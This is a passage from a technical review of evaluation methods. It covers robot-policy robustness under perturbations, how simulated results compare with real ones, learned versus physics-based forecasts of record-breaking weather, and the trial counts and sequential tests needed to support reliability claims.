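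| π0.5 | 69.7 | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| VLANeXt | 68.0 | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |

A policy's behaviour can worsen even when its success rate does not fall. On long tasks with changed backgrounds, π0.5 succeeded slightly more often than on the original tasks (96.9% against 94.6%), but its average jerk rose by 8%. Across all 63 combinations of model, task group and perturbation, larger drops in success rate were moderately correlated (0.4 to 0.56) with larger increases in jerk and gripper movement.

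These figures probably understate the effect of a perturbation, because the worst runs fail and drop out of the comparison. A perturbation that turned every clumsy success into a failure would make the remaining successes look smoother. Comparing only the pairs in which both the clean and the perturbed run succeeded would reduce this problem. All the evidence here comes from simulation, but the lesson applies directly to a claim like the one for the sorting arm, which sets limits on damage to objects and contact with people as well as on unfinished tasks.

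### Real robots

Few trials have used physical robots, and most of them show large losses in performance. Lee and colleagues gave a small SO-101 arm three tabletop tasks, with 20 trials for each task and condition. The arm completed 30 of 60 trials without disruption, but only 21 of 240 when the images were blurred or fogged, the room lights were off, or a mesh covered one camera. The losses were uneven. The arm put a block in a drawer in 10 of 20 trials with the lights on and 9 of 20 with them off.

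Xie and colleagues ran ten trials per condition on another arm. Controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, the arm put a carrot in a bowl in all ten trials with a normal instruction and in none of the ten with nonsense text added to the end. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT had succeeded 93% of the time with similar nonsense text. The policy on the physical arm was trained differently, so the comparison is not clean, but it shows that success in simulation may not carry over to a physical robot.

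Morgan and colleagues compared simulated and real results more systematically, using 700 real trials of ACT on five tasks under seven conditions. Simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in real ones (R² = 0.49). The simulator overestimated success where the robot did badly, with a real success rate of 20% corresponding to about 32% in simulation. It predicted relative success better, with an average error of 12.3 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a severe weakness from a mild one, but not to show that a robot fails no more than once in 20 attempts.

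Simulators differ in how well they predict the real-world ranking of policies, and their accuracy also depends on the kind of change. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five policies, 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlation with reality was 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER, where 1 means identical rankings. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one perfectly under changed instructions but did not correlate with it under visual changes. With only five policies, swapping two adjacent policies in a ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1, so small differences between simulators mean little.

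The simulators also differed in which changes hurt performance most. On the real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt most, followed by changes of layout, while blur and lighting hurt least. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes hurt by far the most. A developer relying on VLA-Arena could therefore work on the wrong weakness. Fine-tuning the policies briefly on data from REALM raised its rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88, apparently by removing failures caused only by unfamiliarity with the simulator.

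Simulated and real results correlate more strongly for overall performance. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated scores and results from 752 real picking tasks, and *RoboLab* (2026) reports that four policies ranked in the same order in simulation and in the real world. Neither result establishes that a simulator can predict the effect of a particular perturbation.

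### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to train on varied conditions. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs in more varied scenes. The success rate on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5% overall, and from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes. With changed starting postures, the rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

Such training can lower clean success. Xie and colleagues argue that a model learns to attend to fine detail from clean data and to ignore it from corrupted data, so training on both at once creates a conflict. They instead train on increasingly severe perturbations first and finish with clean data. In simulation, clean success then fell by only 1 point for OpenVLA and 0.75 for OpenVLA-OFT, and rose by 2.75 for π0. On the real arm, clean success in one task fell from eight to six out of ten, a difference that could easily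 be due to chance.

The larger problem is that the training helped mostly with text changes. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 47% to 68% under the kinds of text changes used in training, but stayed at 69% under visual changes held out of training. One held-out type of noise reduced the trained model's success rate by 6 points more than it reduced the original's. Under a stronger form of Gaussian noise, OpenVLA succeeded 1% of the time both before and after this training, while another method that trains on heavy noise reached 61%. Developers should therefore choose training perturbations from the conditions the robot will meet and keep other perturbations for testing.

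Choosing a model's design by its benchmark score is a less obvious way of tuning to the benchmark than training on it. VLANeXt was chosen from many designs because it had the best LIBERO-Plus score, so that score probably overstates how well the model would handle new kinds of change.

Changes in hardware or design work better against some weaknesses. In tests by Fei and colleagues, when the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with an additional wrist camera and 16.8% without one. However, the policy then depends on the wrist camera, and *RoboLab* reports that policies were highly sensitive to small shifts in that camera's position. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses its movements relative to the observed scene instead of in fixed room coordinates. It succeeded 66.0% of the time when the starting posture was changed, while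 most of the earlier models succeeded less than 45% of the time.

A policy can also adapt during a run. Lee and colleagues' method uses the unexecuted end of the last action chunk, which the policy planned before the image was disrupted, as a training target for the next one. This raised SmolVLA's success rate under visual disruptions from 43.9% to 53.2% and lowered its success rate without disruptions by one percentage point. But each update took 559 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, compared with 135 for an ordinary prediction, and the robot waited during each update. When the image was disrupted from the start, there was no good plan to learn from, and the method made almost no difference.

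### Several changes at once

All of these tests mostly change one thing at a time, but a robot working at dusk may face low light, motion blur and a tired user's vague instructions together. If perturbations A and B acted independently, their relative success rates would multiply:

(success with both ÷ clean success) = (success with A ÷ clean success) × (success with B ÷ clean success)

If two changes act independently and each leaves a policy with 80% of its success rate under unchanged conditions, both together should leave it with 64%. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each single change and each pair. Their measure of interaction was consistently negative, meaning that multiplying the fractions retained under each single change overestimated success under the pair.

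The effect varies between models, however. The results of Xie and colleagues for models without their extra training allow the same calculation for nonsense text combined with altered image colours. All figures are success rates in per cent:

| Model | Clean | Text only | Colour only | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.3 | 25.8 | 66.5 | 24.4 | 12.0 |
| π0 | 89.8 | 39.0 | 91.5 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
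| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 95.3 |

OpenVLA did half as well as the product predicts, while the other two did about as well or slightly better.

Testing every combination is impractical. The 22 perturbations in LIBERO-MOR form 231 pairs. With three strengths per perturbation and 200 rollouts per setting, the pairs alone would take 415,800 rollouts per model. An evaluator can start with changes that share a cause in the operating domain, such as darkness and blur, and add one condition with everything changed at once, as Colosseum V2 does. Single-change runs are still necessary because a failure under six simultaneous changes gives an engineer little idea which change caused it.

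## Judging forecasts of record-breaking weather

Evaluators cannot alter the atmosphere to test a weather model, as they can dim the lights to test a robot. The nearest equivalent is to check the model's forecasts of weather more extreme than anything in its training data. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether learned models fail this test, and much of the disagreement was about how to score it.

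### The case against the learned models

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. Each of the four produces a single forecast instead of an ensemble. The team counted a 2020 value as a record if it was above the highest temperature, below the lowest temperature or above the highest wind speed in the ERA5 reconstruction for 1979 to 2017, for the same month and the same land cell of a global grid. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many records because it covers many cells.

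The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020. But on record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time (the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes), and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The learned models forecast too few records. They also fell short by an amount that grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

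Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018. They concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, which probabilistic models trained on the same data probably share. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), team member Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Why a perfect average forecast falls short

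Most models that produce a single forecast are trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes, as it does in blurred rollouts. Suppose that a day's departure from normal temperature is the sum of a predictable part with variance 4 and unpredictable noise with variance 1, and that the two are independent and normally distributed around zero. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is then the predictable part. On days when it forecasts 4 degrees above normal, the outcome averages 4 degrees above normal, so the forecast is unbiased on those days.

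Now select the days on which the outcome was 5. These tend to be days when the noise also pushed the temperature up. The predictable part supplies four-fifths of the variance, and on average it supplies four-fifths of the departure:

average forecast = outcome × 4 / (4 + 1)

When the outcome is 5 above normal, the perfect forecast averages 4, and when it is 10 above, the forecast averages 8, so the shortfall doubles from 1 to 2. The forecast also exceeds 5 on only 0.6% of days, compared with 1.3% for the real temperature, because it leaves out the noise. A perfect average forecast therefore has both of the faults that Zhang and colleagues found. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that the shortfall does not depend on the normal distribution. For a given forecast situation, selecting outcomes above a threshold makes a perfect average forecast look too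 low, and raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

Evaluators who look only at days when an extreme occurred reward exaggerated forecasts, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. In the example, multiplying every forecast by 1.25 would remove the shortfall on extreme days but raise the mean squared error over all days from 1 to 1.25.

But selection cannot be the whole explanation, because HRES was judged on the same selected cases. If HRES consisted of the same predictable part plus independent noise, it would also average 4 and 8, with larger errors. To do better on records, a model has to contain more information about them or predict extremes too readily. Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma, so they also compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both forecasts exceeded the old record, whether or not it was then broken, and HRES still did better.

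In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the information in each model's forecasts from any exaggeration. They recalibrated every model in the same way, replacing each forecast with a range of outcomes based on what tended to follow forecasts of that size. GraphCast then beat HRES on record-breaking temperature, wind, air pressure and 24-hour rainfall at every lead time tested, from one to ten days. The recalibration used the same 2020 data as the test, so the scores measure the information in the forecasts but overstate what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

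Biegert and colleagues also describe parallel work on heat, cold and wind records in 2022 that used the same starting data and the same verification data for all the models. After recalibration, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead at longer ones. The learned models mainly erred by missing extremes, while HRES mainly gave false alarms. HRES therefore probably had better information about records in the first days of a forecast. At longer lead times, much of its apparent advantage seems to come from forecasting extremes more often.

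### Scoring probabilities

An ensemble can give a 20% chance of a record even if its average forecast stays below the record. Evaluators score such forecasts with three related measures, and lower is better on all three.

The Brier score applies to a yes-or-no event, such as a record. If the forecast probability is p, the score is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it does not. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z:

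CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted CRPS uses the same formula but integrates only over values of z above a chosen threshold, such as the old record.

Suppose the old record is 40 °C and an ensemble of four members forecasts 38, 39, 41 and 42 °C. The temperature then reaches 43 °C. F is 0.25 between 38 and 39, 0.5 between 39 and 41, 0.75 between 41 and 42, and 1 between 42 and 43, whereas a perfect forecast would have 0 throughout. The CRPS is 0.25² + 2 × 0.5² + 0.75² + 1² = 2.125. The threshold-weighted version keeps only the part above 40 °C, which is 0.5² + 0.75² + 1² = 1.8125. The table adds a day that reaches only 39 °C, and a second ensemble that always forecasts 43 °C:

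| Members | Outcome | Brier score for a record | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 39, 41, 42 | 43 °C | 0.25 | 2.13 | 1.81 |
| 38, 39, 41, 42 | 39 °C | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 43, 43, 43, 43 | 43 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 43, 43, 43, 43 | 39 °C | 1 | 4 | 3 |

An evaluator who scored only the 43-degree day would choose the ensemble that always forecasts 43 °C. Its false alarms count against it only if the average includes the other days. All three scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, but only if evaluators set the threshold in advance and score every day.

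### The reply on heat records

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to compare two Google ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The comparison covers forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Weather services rarely issue raw model output, so the team also tested the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction.

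| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Physics-based, corrected | Physics-based, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Expected records ÷ observed records, three days ahead | 1.03 | About 1.05 | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| Share of records above every member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The last row is the weakest evidence, despite having the most striking numbers, because it counts only the occasions when a record fell. An ensemble can score better on this measure by forecasting extremes too often. The corrected physics-based ensemble did as well as WeatherNext 2 on it while forecasting 39% more records than occurred. WeatherNext 2 also has 64 members against 50, which gives it slightly more chances to reach the outcome. The Brier score is stronger evidence because it also penalises false alarms, and both learned models still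 do better on it.

The middle row is one half of a check called tail calibration, which asks whether probabilities are trustworthy for extremes in particular. Extremes should occur as often as the forecasts imply. When the outcome y does exceed the threshold t, its size should also match the forecast, so that over many cases the quantity

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both learned models came close to this. A model can be well calibrated on ordinary days and still fail the check.

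On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than any member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast 36 or 12 hours earlier. The learned models, particularly WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

At least for record heat, these results contradict the expectation that probabilistic models would do worse than physics-based ones. They do not show that learned models extrapolate well. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still have limits beyond their training data, even though they did no worse than the physics-based ensemble in 2022. ECMWF has since increased that ensemble's resolution.

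### Deeper records, cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year, from two to ten days ahead. They measured how far a record was broken by dividing the margin over the old record by the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's extreme. For heat two days ahead, the learned models beat the physics-based ensemble in threshold-weighted CRPS by 18% to 34% at the old record and by 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it. At ten days, the gains were 2% to 10% at the old record and 26% to 46% at two standard deviations beyond it.

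For cold, the gains at the old record were 34% to 41% two days ahead and 9% to 17% ten days ahead, and they mostly persisted when the record was broken by a wider margin. The wind results were less consistent. Two days ahead, three of the models beat the physics-based ensemble by 16% to 19%, but GenCast-mini, a small version of Google's GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and a model called U-Cast were each about 5% worse than the ensemble for winds two standard deviations beyond the old record. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every margin and lead time.

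The growing advantage for heat is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems. Only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded the old heat record by two standard deviations, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. In two-day forecasts, the physics-based ensemble predicted 8.3 times as many exceedances this large as occurred, so a learned model could gain a lot by raising fewer false alarms. Even when the threshold was the old record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from cases where no record was broken. Where a record was broken, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble.

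Fewer false alarms save money for a city that pays to open cooling centres each time, but they don't help it prepare for the heatwave that does arrive. The results for cold are better. On cold records at least two standard deviations deep, WeatherNext 2 forecast the records themselves better than the physics-based ensemble, with about half its threshold-weighted CRPS (0.38 against 0.74).

### Which dataset counts as the truth

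Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records, but Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many that broke the old record by a wide margin. The studies differed in the record margins they examined, their grids, and the dataset they treated as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, while Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from. Both datasets blend measurements with a physics-based model, but the operational analysis uses a newer model and a finer grid. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, and only 317,268 were in both.

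Changing the dataset can reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to the single forecasts for 2020, picked out the records in ERA5 and measured the same two-day forecasts against each dataset. The table gives the root mean square errors:

| Records | Measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
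| Heat (°C) | Operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s) | Operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES ranks worst against one dataset and best against the other, for the same forecasts and events. For wind, it ranks best against both, so the original finding is more robust there. In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, as is common in the field. When they repeated the test with the operational analysis as the truth for every model, HRES performed best again, even compared with a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on that analysis.

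The reply on heat also depends on the dataset. Both Google models had worse Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble for records three days ahead when measured against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues therefore used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours.

The learned models did better than the physics-based one against station data, but they missed a much larger share of records there than against the operational analysis. About half of the station records (50% to 52%) were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. One likely reason for these high miss rates is that a grid-cell forecast describes an area, whereas a thermometer measures one spot. A city that issues warnings based on its own weather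 station should plan around the 50% figure rather than the 9% to 17% measured against the operational analysis.

### Removing strong storms from the training data

A temperature that breaks a local record may still be common elsewhere in a global model's training data. For example, 40 °C is extraordinary in London but not in Seville. Removing extremes from the training data is a stricter test. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an older model that produces single forecasts.

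They trained one version on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For the second, they removed every sample in which air pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which corresponds roughly to a tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. For the third, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones (below 970 hPa in ERA5) from 2018 to 2023.

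The versions trained on strong storms forecast these cyclones fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without such storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Its accuracy on global weather was about the same as that of the other versions, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem. The forecaster's dilemma cannot explain the difference, because all three versions were tested on the same 20 storms.

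Removing strong storms in only one ocean from the training data did much less harm. The model still forecast that every tested storm in that ocean would intensify, and it predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. Training on strong storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure but form differently, did not help. FourCastNet apparently needed examples of the same kind of storm, though they could come from another ocean. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the researchers reached the same conclusion from the unprecedented rain over Dubai in 2024, and that adding as few as five simulated extreme events to the training data can substantially improve forecasts of such events.

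This supports a narrower version of the original criticism. A learned model can forecast a local record if similar events have happened elsewhere, but it may fail without warning on an event unlike any in its training data. Current ensembles may do better than FourCastNet, and retraining them without the strongest storms would test this.

### The 2025 cyclones

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherNext 2 on tropical cyclones from 2025. They turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a probability map and scored it by the probability density at the storm's actual position. WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms. However, its peak winds were too weak, while those of the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. WeatherNext 2's ensemble was also imperfectly calibrated.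 An emergency planner could therefore rely on it more for a cyclone's track than for its wind speed.

The test includes only storms that reached hurricane strength and that enough members of every ensemble predicted, which left 41 of 53. It therefore cannot measure how often an ensemble predicts a cyclone that never forms. Chalumeau and colleagues also note that in another benchmark, TCBench, an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks more accurately than the learned ensembles tested there.

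### A procedure for checking extremes

The evidence in favour of learned ensembles on heat records comes mostly from one year, 2022, and one year contains few independent heatwaves. There is much less evidence on rain. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases, and Biegert and colleagues used grid cells up to about 170 km across, which are far too coarse for a cloudburst over one town. No test on past years can show how a model will perform in a warmer climate, where the weather may break records by larger margins. An operator who wants to use a model for warnings should therefore repeat the check locally and each year:

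1. Set the thresholds from historical data for each place, month and time of day before looking at the test year. Include the 99th percentile as well as the record, because records alone may be too few to measure anything.
2. Score every forecast, including those for days when nothing extreme happened, using the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS. Compare the model with a statistically corrected physics-based ensemble as well as a raw one.
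3. Split the improvement into days with and without an extreme, to find out whether the model catches more extremes or raises fewer false alarms.
4. Check tail calibration at each threshold, separately by region and lead time, because too many forecast records in one region can cancel out too few in another.
5. Measure all the models against the same dataset, then repeat the comparison with a second one, preferably local station measurements. If the ranking changes, report both results.
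6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling blocks of several days, as Wessel and colleagues did with five-day blocks. Treating every grid cell as a separate event would make a single heatwave look like thousands of independent successes.

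## How many trials a reliability claim needs

Researchers usually test a robot policy on a physical robot 10 to 20 times per task. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models and found that most used this many trials and none gave a confidence interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands. Of these, 89 reported real-robot experiments, and 19 of those left out the number of trials. Where papers gave a count for each task or condition, the most common was 10 and the median was 15.

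Ten trials are enough to show that a robot can do a task, but far too few to support most of the claims a buyer or regulator cares about.

### What 20 successes in 20 trials support

A confidence interval is a range of true success rates compatible with a test result. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the rate at which a result at least this good would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which a result at least this bad would occur 2.5% of the time. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower end is about 83%, the solution of p²⁰ = 0.025.

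The Wilson interval is an approximation that needs no special software. If p̂ is the observed success rate in n trials and z is 1.96, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% | 83% to 94% |

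The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval is narrower and contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but slightly less often for some true rates. The exact interval is therefore the better choice for a safety limit. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unsuitable here because it gives an interval from 100% to 100% after 20 successes in 20 trials.

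Abuelsamen calculates that with 20 trials each, two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points are not statistically distinguishable, so the difference could be due to chance. Measuring a single success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot completes n tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate were q, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

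(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. To show that a robot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure. If the test plan allows one failure, it needs about 4,700 tasks, and if it allows two, about 6,300. (The rule gives a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% on the side of high failure rates. After 20 clean trials, the one-sided bound is 86% success, slightly above the 83% of the two-sided interval.)

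A robot that only just meets the claim will almost certainly fail the test. One that fails on average once in 3,000 tasks, a third of the claimed rate, has a 37% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. Even one that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 74% chance. A developer who expects a few failures should therefore plan a longer test that allows for them.

The limits in the sorting arm's claim need very different amounts of testing. Showing that the arm leaves fewer than 1 in 20 tasks unfinished takes 59 clean tasks, or about an hour at 60 tasks an hour. Showing that it damages an object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks takes 50 hours. Testing the limit on unintended contact, once per 10,000 hours, takes 30,000 clean hours, or about three and a half years for one arm running around the clock. Testing the limit on injuries, once per million hours, takes 3 million clean hours, which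 is about 340 years for one arm or 3.4 years for 100 arms.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research institute RAND, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. In the year they used, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

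Even that would not show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, the fleet would have to drive more than 10 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing any improvement. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covered 56.7 million driverless miles, about a fifth of 275 million, which is too few to establish how the death rates compare even if nobody had died. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so fleet crash records become useful far sooner for injury rates.

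Showing that a system meets aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 340 years for a thousand. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that the usual ways around this problem also fail. One such method is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. At such low failure rates, the gaps become too long to observe, so the extrapolation goes far beyond the data.

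Another shortcut is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure probabilities, so that three programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours would have a combined failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Butler and Finelli object that confirming that the programs fail independently takes as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. The shortcut is probably even less suitable for learned policies, because developers often train them on the same data. Evidence for such low failure rates has to come at least partly from the system's design.

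### Comparing two policies

Developers more often want to know whether a new policy beats an old one. The most efficient design is to run both from the same starting states and compare them on the pairs of runs in which only one succeeded. If the policies were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that succeeded in any such pair. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports 19 pairs in which the new policy did better and eight in which it did worse. Equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven 5.2% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

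The number of pairs needed depends on the difference in success rates, d, and on the share of pairs in which the outcomes differ, D. For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it is about

(1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

If the outcomes differ in 30% of pairs, the formula gives 57 pairs for a 20-point difference, 233 for 10 points and about 940 for 5 points. Arkhangelskiy says a 5-point difference requires 600 to 1,500 pairs for each combination of conditions.

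Simulated tests can be large enough to detect much smaller differences. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a modified policy with π0.5 on the 10,030 scenarios of LIBERO-Plus. Only the modified policy succeeded in 661 scenarios, and only π0.5 succeeded in 484. Chance would almost never produce this 1.8-point gain. In *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), one version of a policy led another by 0.51 points on LIBERO-Plus, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. The other version led by 0.65 points on the original LIBERO. The developers deployed the version with the higher LIBERO-Plus score but acknowledged that its lead was within the noise.

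### Most claimed records on LIBERO are unproven

In March 2026, 79 papers reported results on LIBERO. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) checked whether claims to have beaten the previous best result were statistically significant. Most papers publish only an average, so the study calculated the best and worst cases consistent with each pair of averages.

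Suppose a new policy raises success from 95% to 97% on the same 500 episodes, cutting failures from 25 to 15. Whether that improvement is statistically significant depends on how many failures the new policy fixed and how many it caused. The improvement is clearly significant if the policy fixed ten failures and caused none, but not if it fixed all 25 and failed in 15 episodes where the old policy had succeeded.

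Only 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO were statistically significant under every set of episode results consistent with the published averages, compared with 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The other improvements may still be real, and publishing the result of each episode would settle many of these cases without any new trials. But a buyer should give very little weight to a one-point lead on LIBERO.

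### Why looking early inflates false positives

An ordinary significance test gives too many false positives if the evaluator checks the results after every few trials and stops once they look convincing, which is tempting when the robot is expensive. Each check is another opportunity for a convincing result to occur by chance. For two equally good policies and a test at the 5% level, five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%, and 20 checks raise it to about 25%.

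The same thing happens with the rule of three. Suppose an evaluator plans a test of 3,000 tasks with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,700 tasks, the number required when one failure is allowed. A robot whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 now has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A sequential test lets the evaluator check the results after each trial and stop early, because it accounts for all of these checks in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for success-or-failure results. The evaluator first fixes a maximum number of trials per policy, say 500, and an acceptable false-positive rate, say 5%. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the trials, at 0.01% each. For every possible pair of success counts after each trial, a computer calculates the probability that two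 equally good policies would reach it without having stopped earlier. It then marks as many pairs as possible as stopping points while keeping the total chance of a false positive within the amount allowed so far, which is 0.5% after 50 trials.

The team used STEP to compare an early and a late version of the same policy on a two-armed robot folding a towel. The versions succeeded 56% and 92% of the time over 50 trials each, and STEP would have stopped after 19 trials each. Raising the maximum from 50 trials to 500 delayed the decision only to trial 23. Two publicly available policies had closer success rates, putting a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, and 100 trials each were too few for any of the sequential tests to reach a decision.

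STEP's reported saving of up to 32% in trials is relative to other sequential tests. In a simulated comparison over several tasks, it needed 392 trials per policy, while the two other methods needed 554 and 578. The saving over a fixed number of trials depends on how large that number was and how much the policies differ in performance.

A sequential test tends to stop when one policy has been lucky, so the success rates at that point exaggerate the difference between the policies. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid for these rates. Evaluators should instead use a confidence sequence, a kind of interval that remains valid no matter when the test stops.

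### Graded scores

A success-or-failure result treats a robot that completes 90% of a task the same as one that never moves. In March 2026, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed. Their test, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets on the new policy. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

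1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where ξ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the stake placed on that bet. The evaluator can change ξ as results come in, but has to set it before each pair of trials. If the new policy is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the stake does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator looks. Reaching 20 is therefore grounds to stop and conclude that the new policy is better. With ξ at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeds would multiply the stake by 1.5⁸, or about 26.

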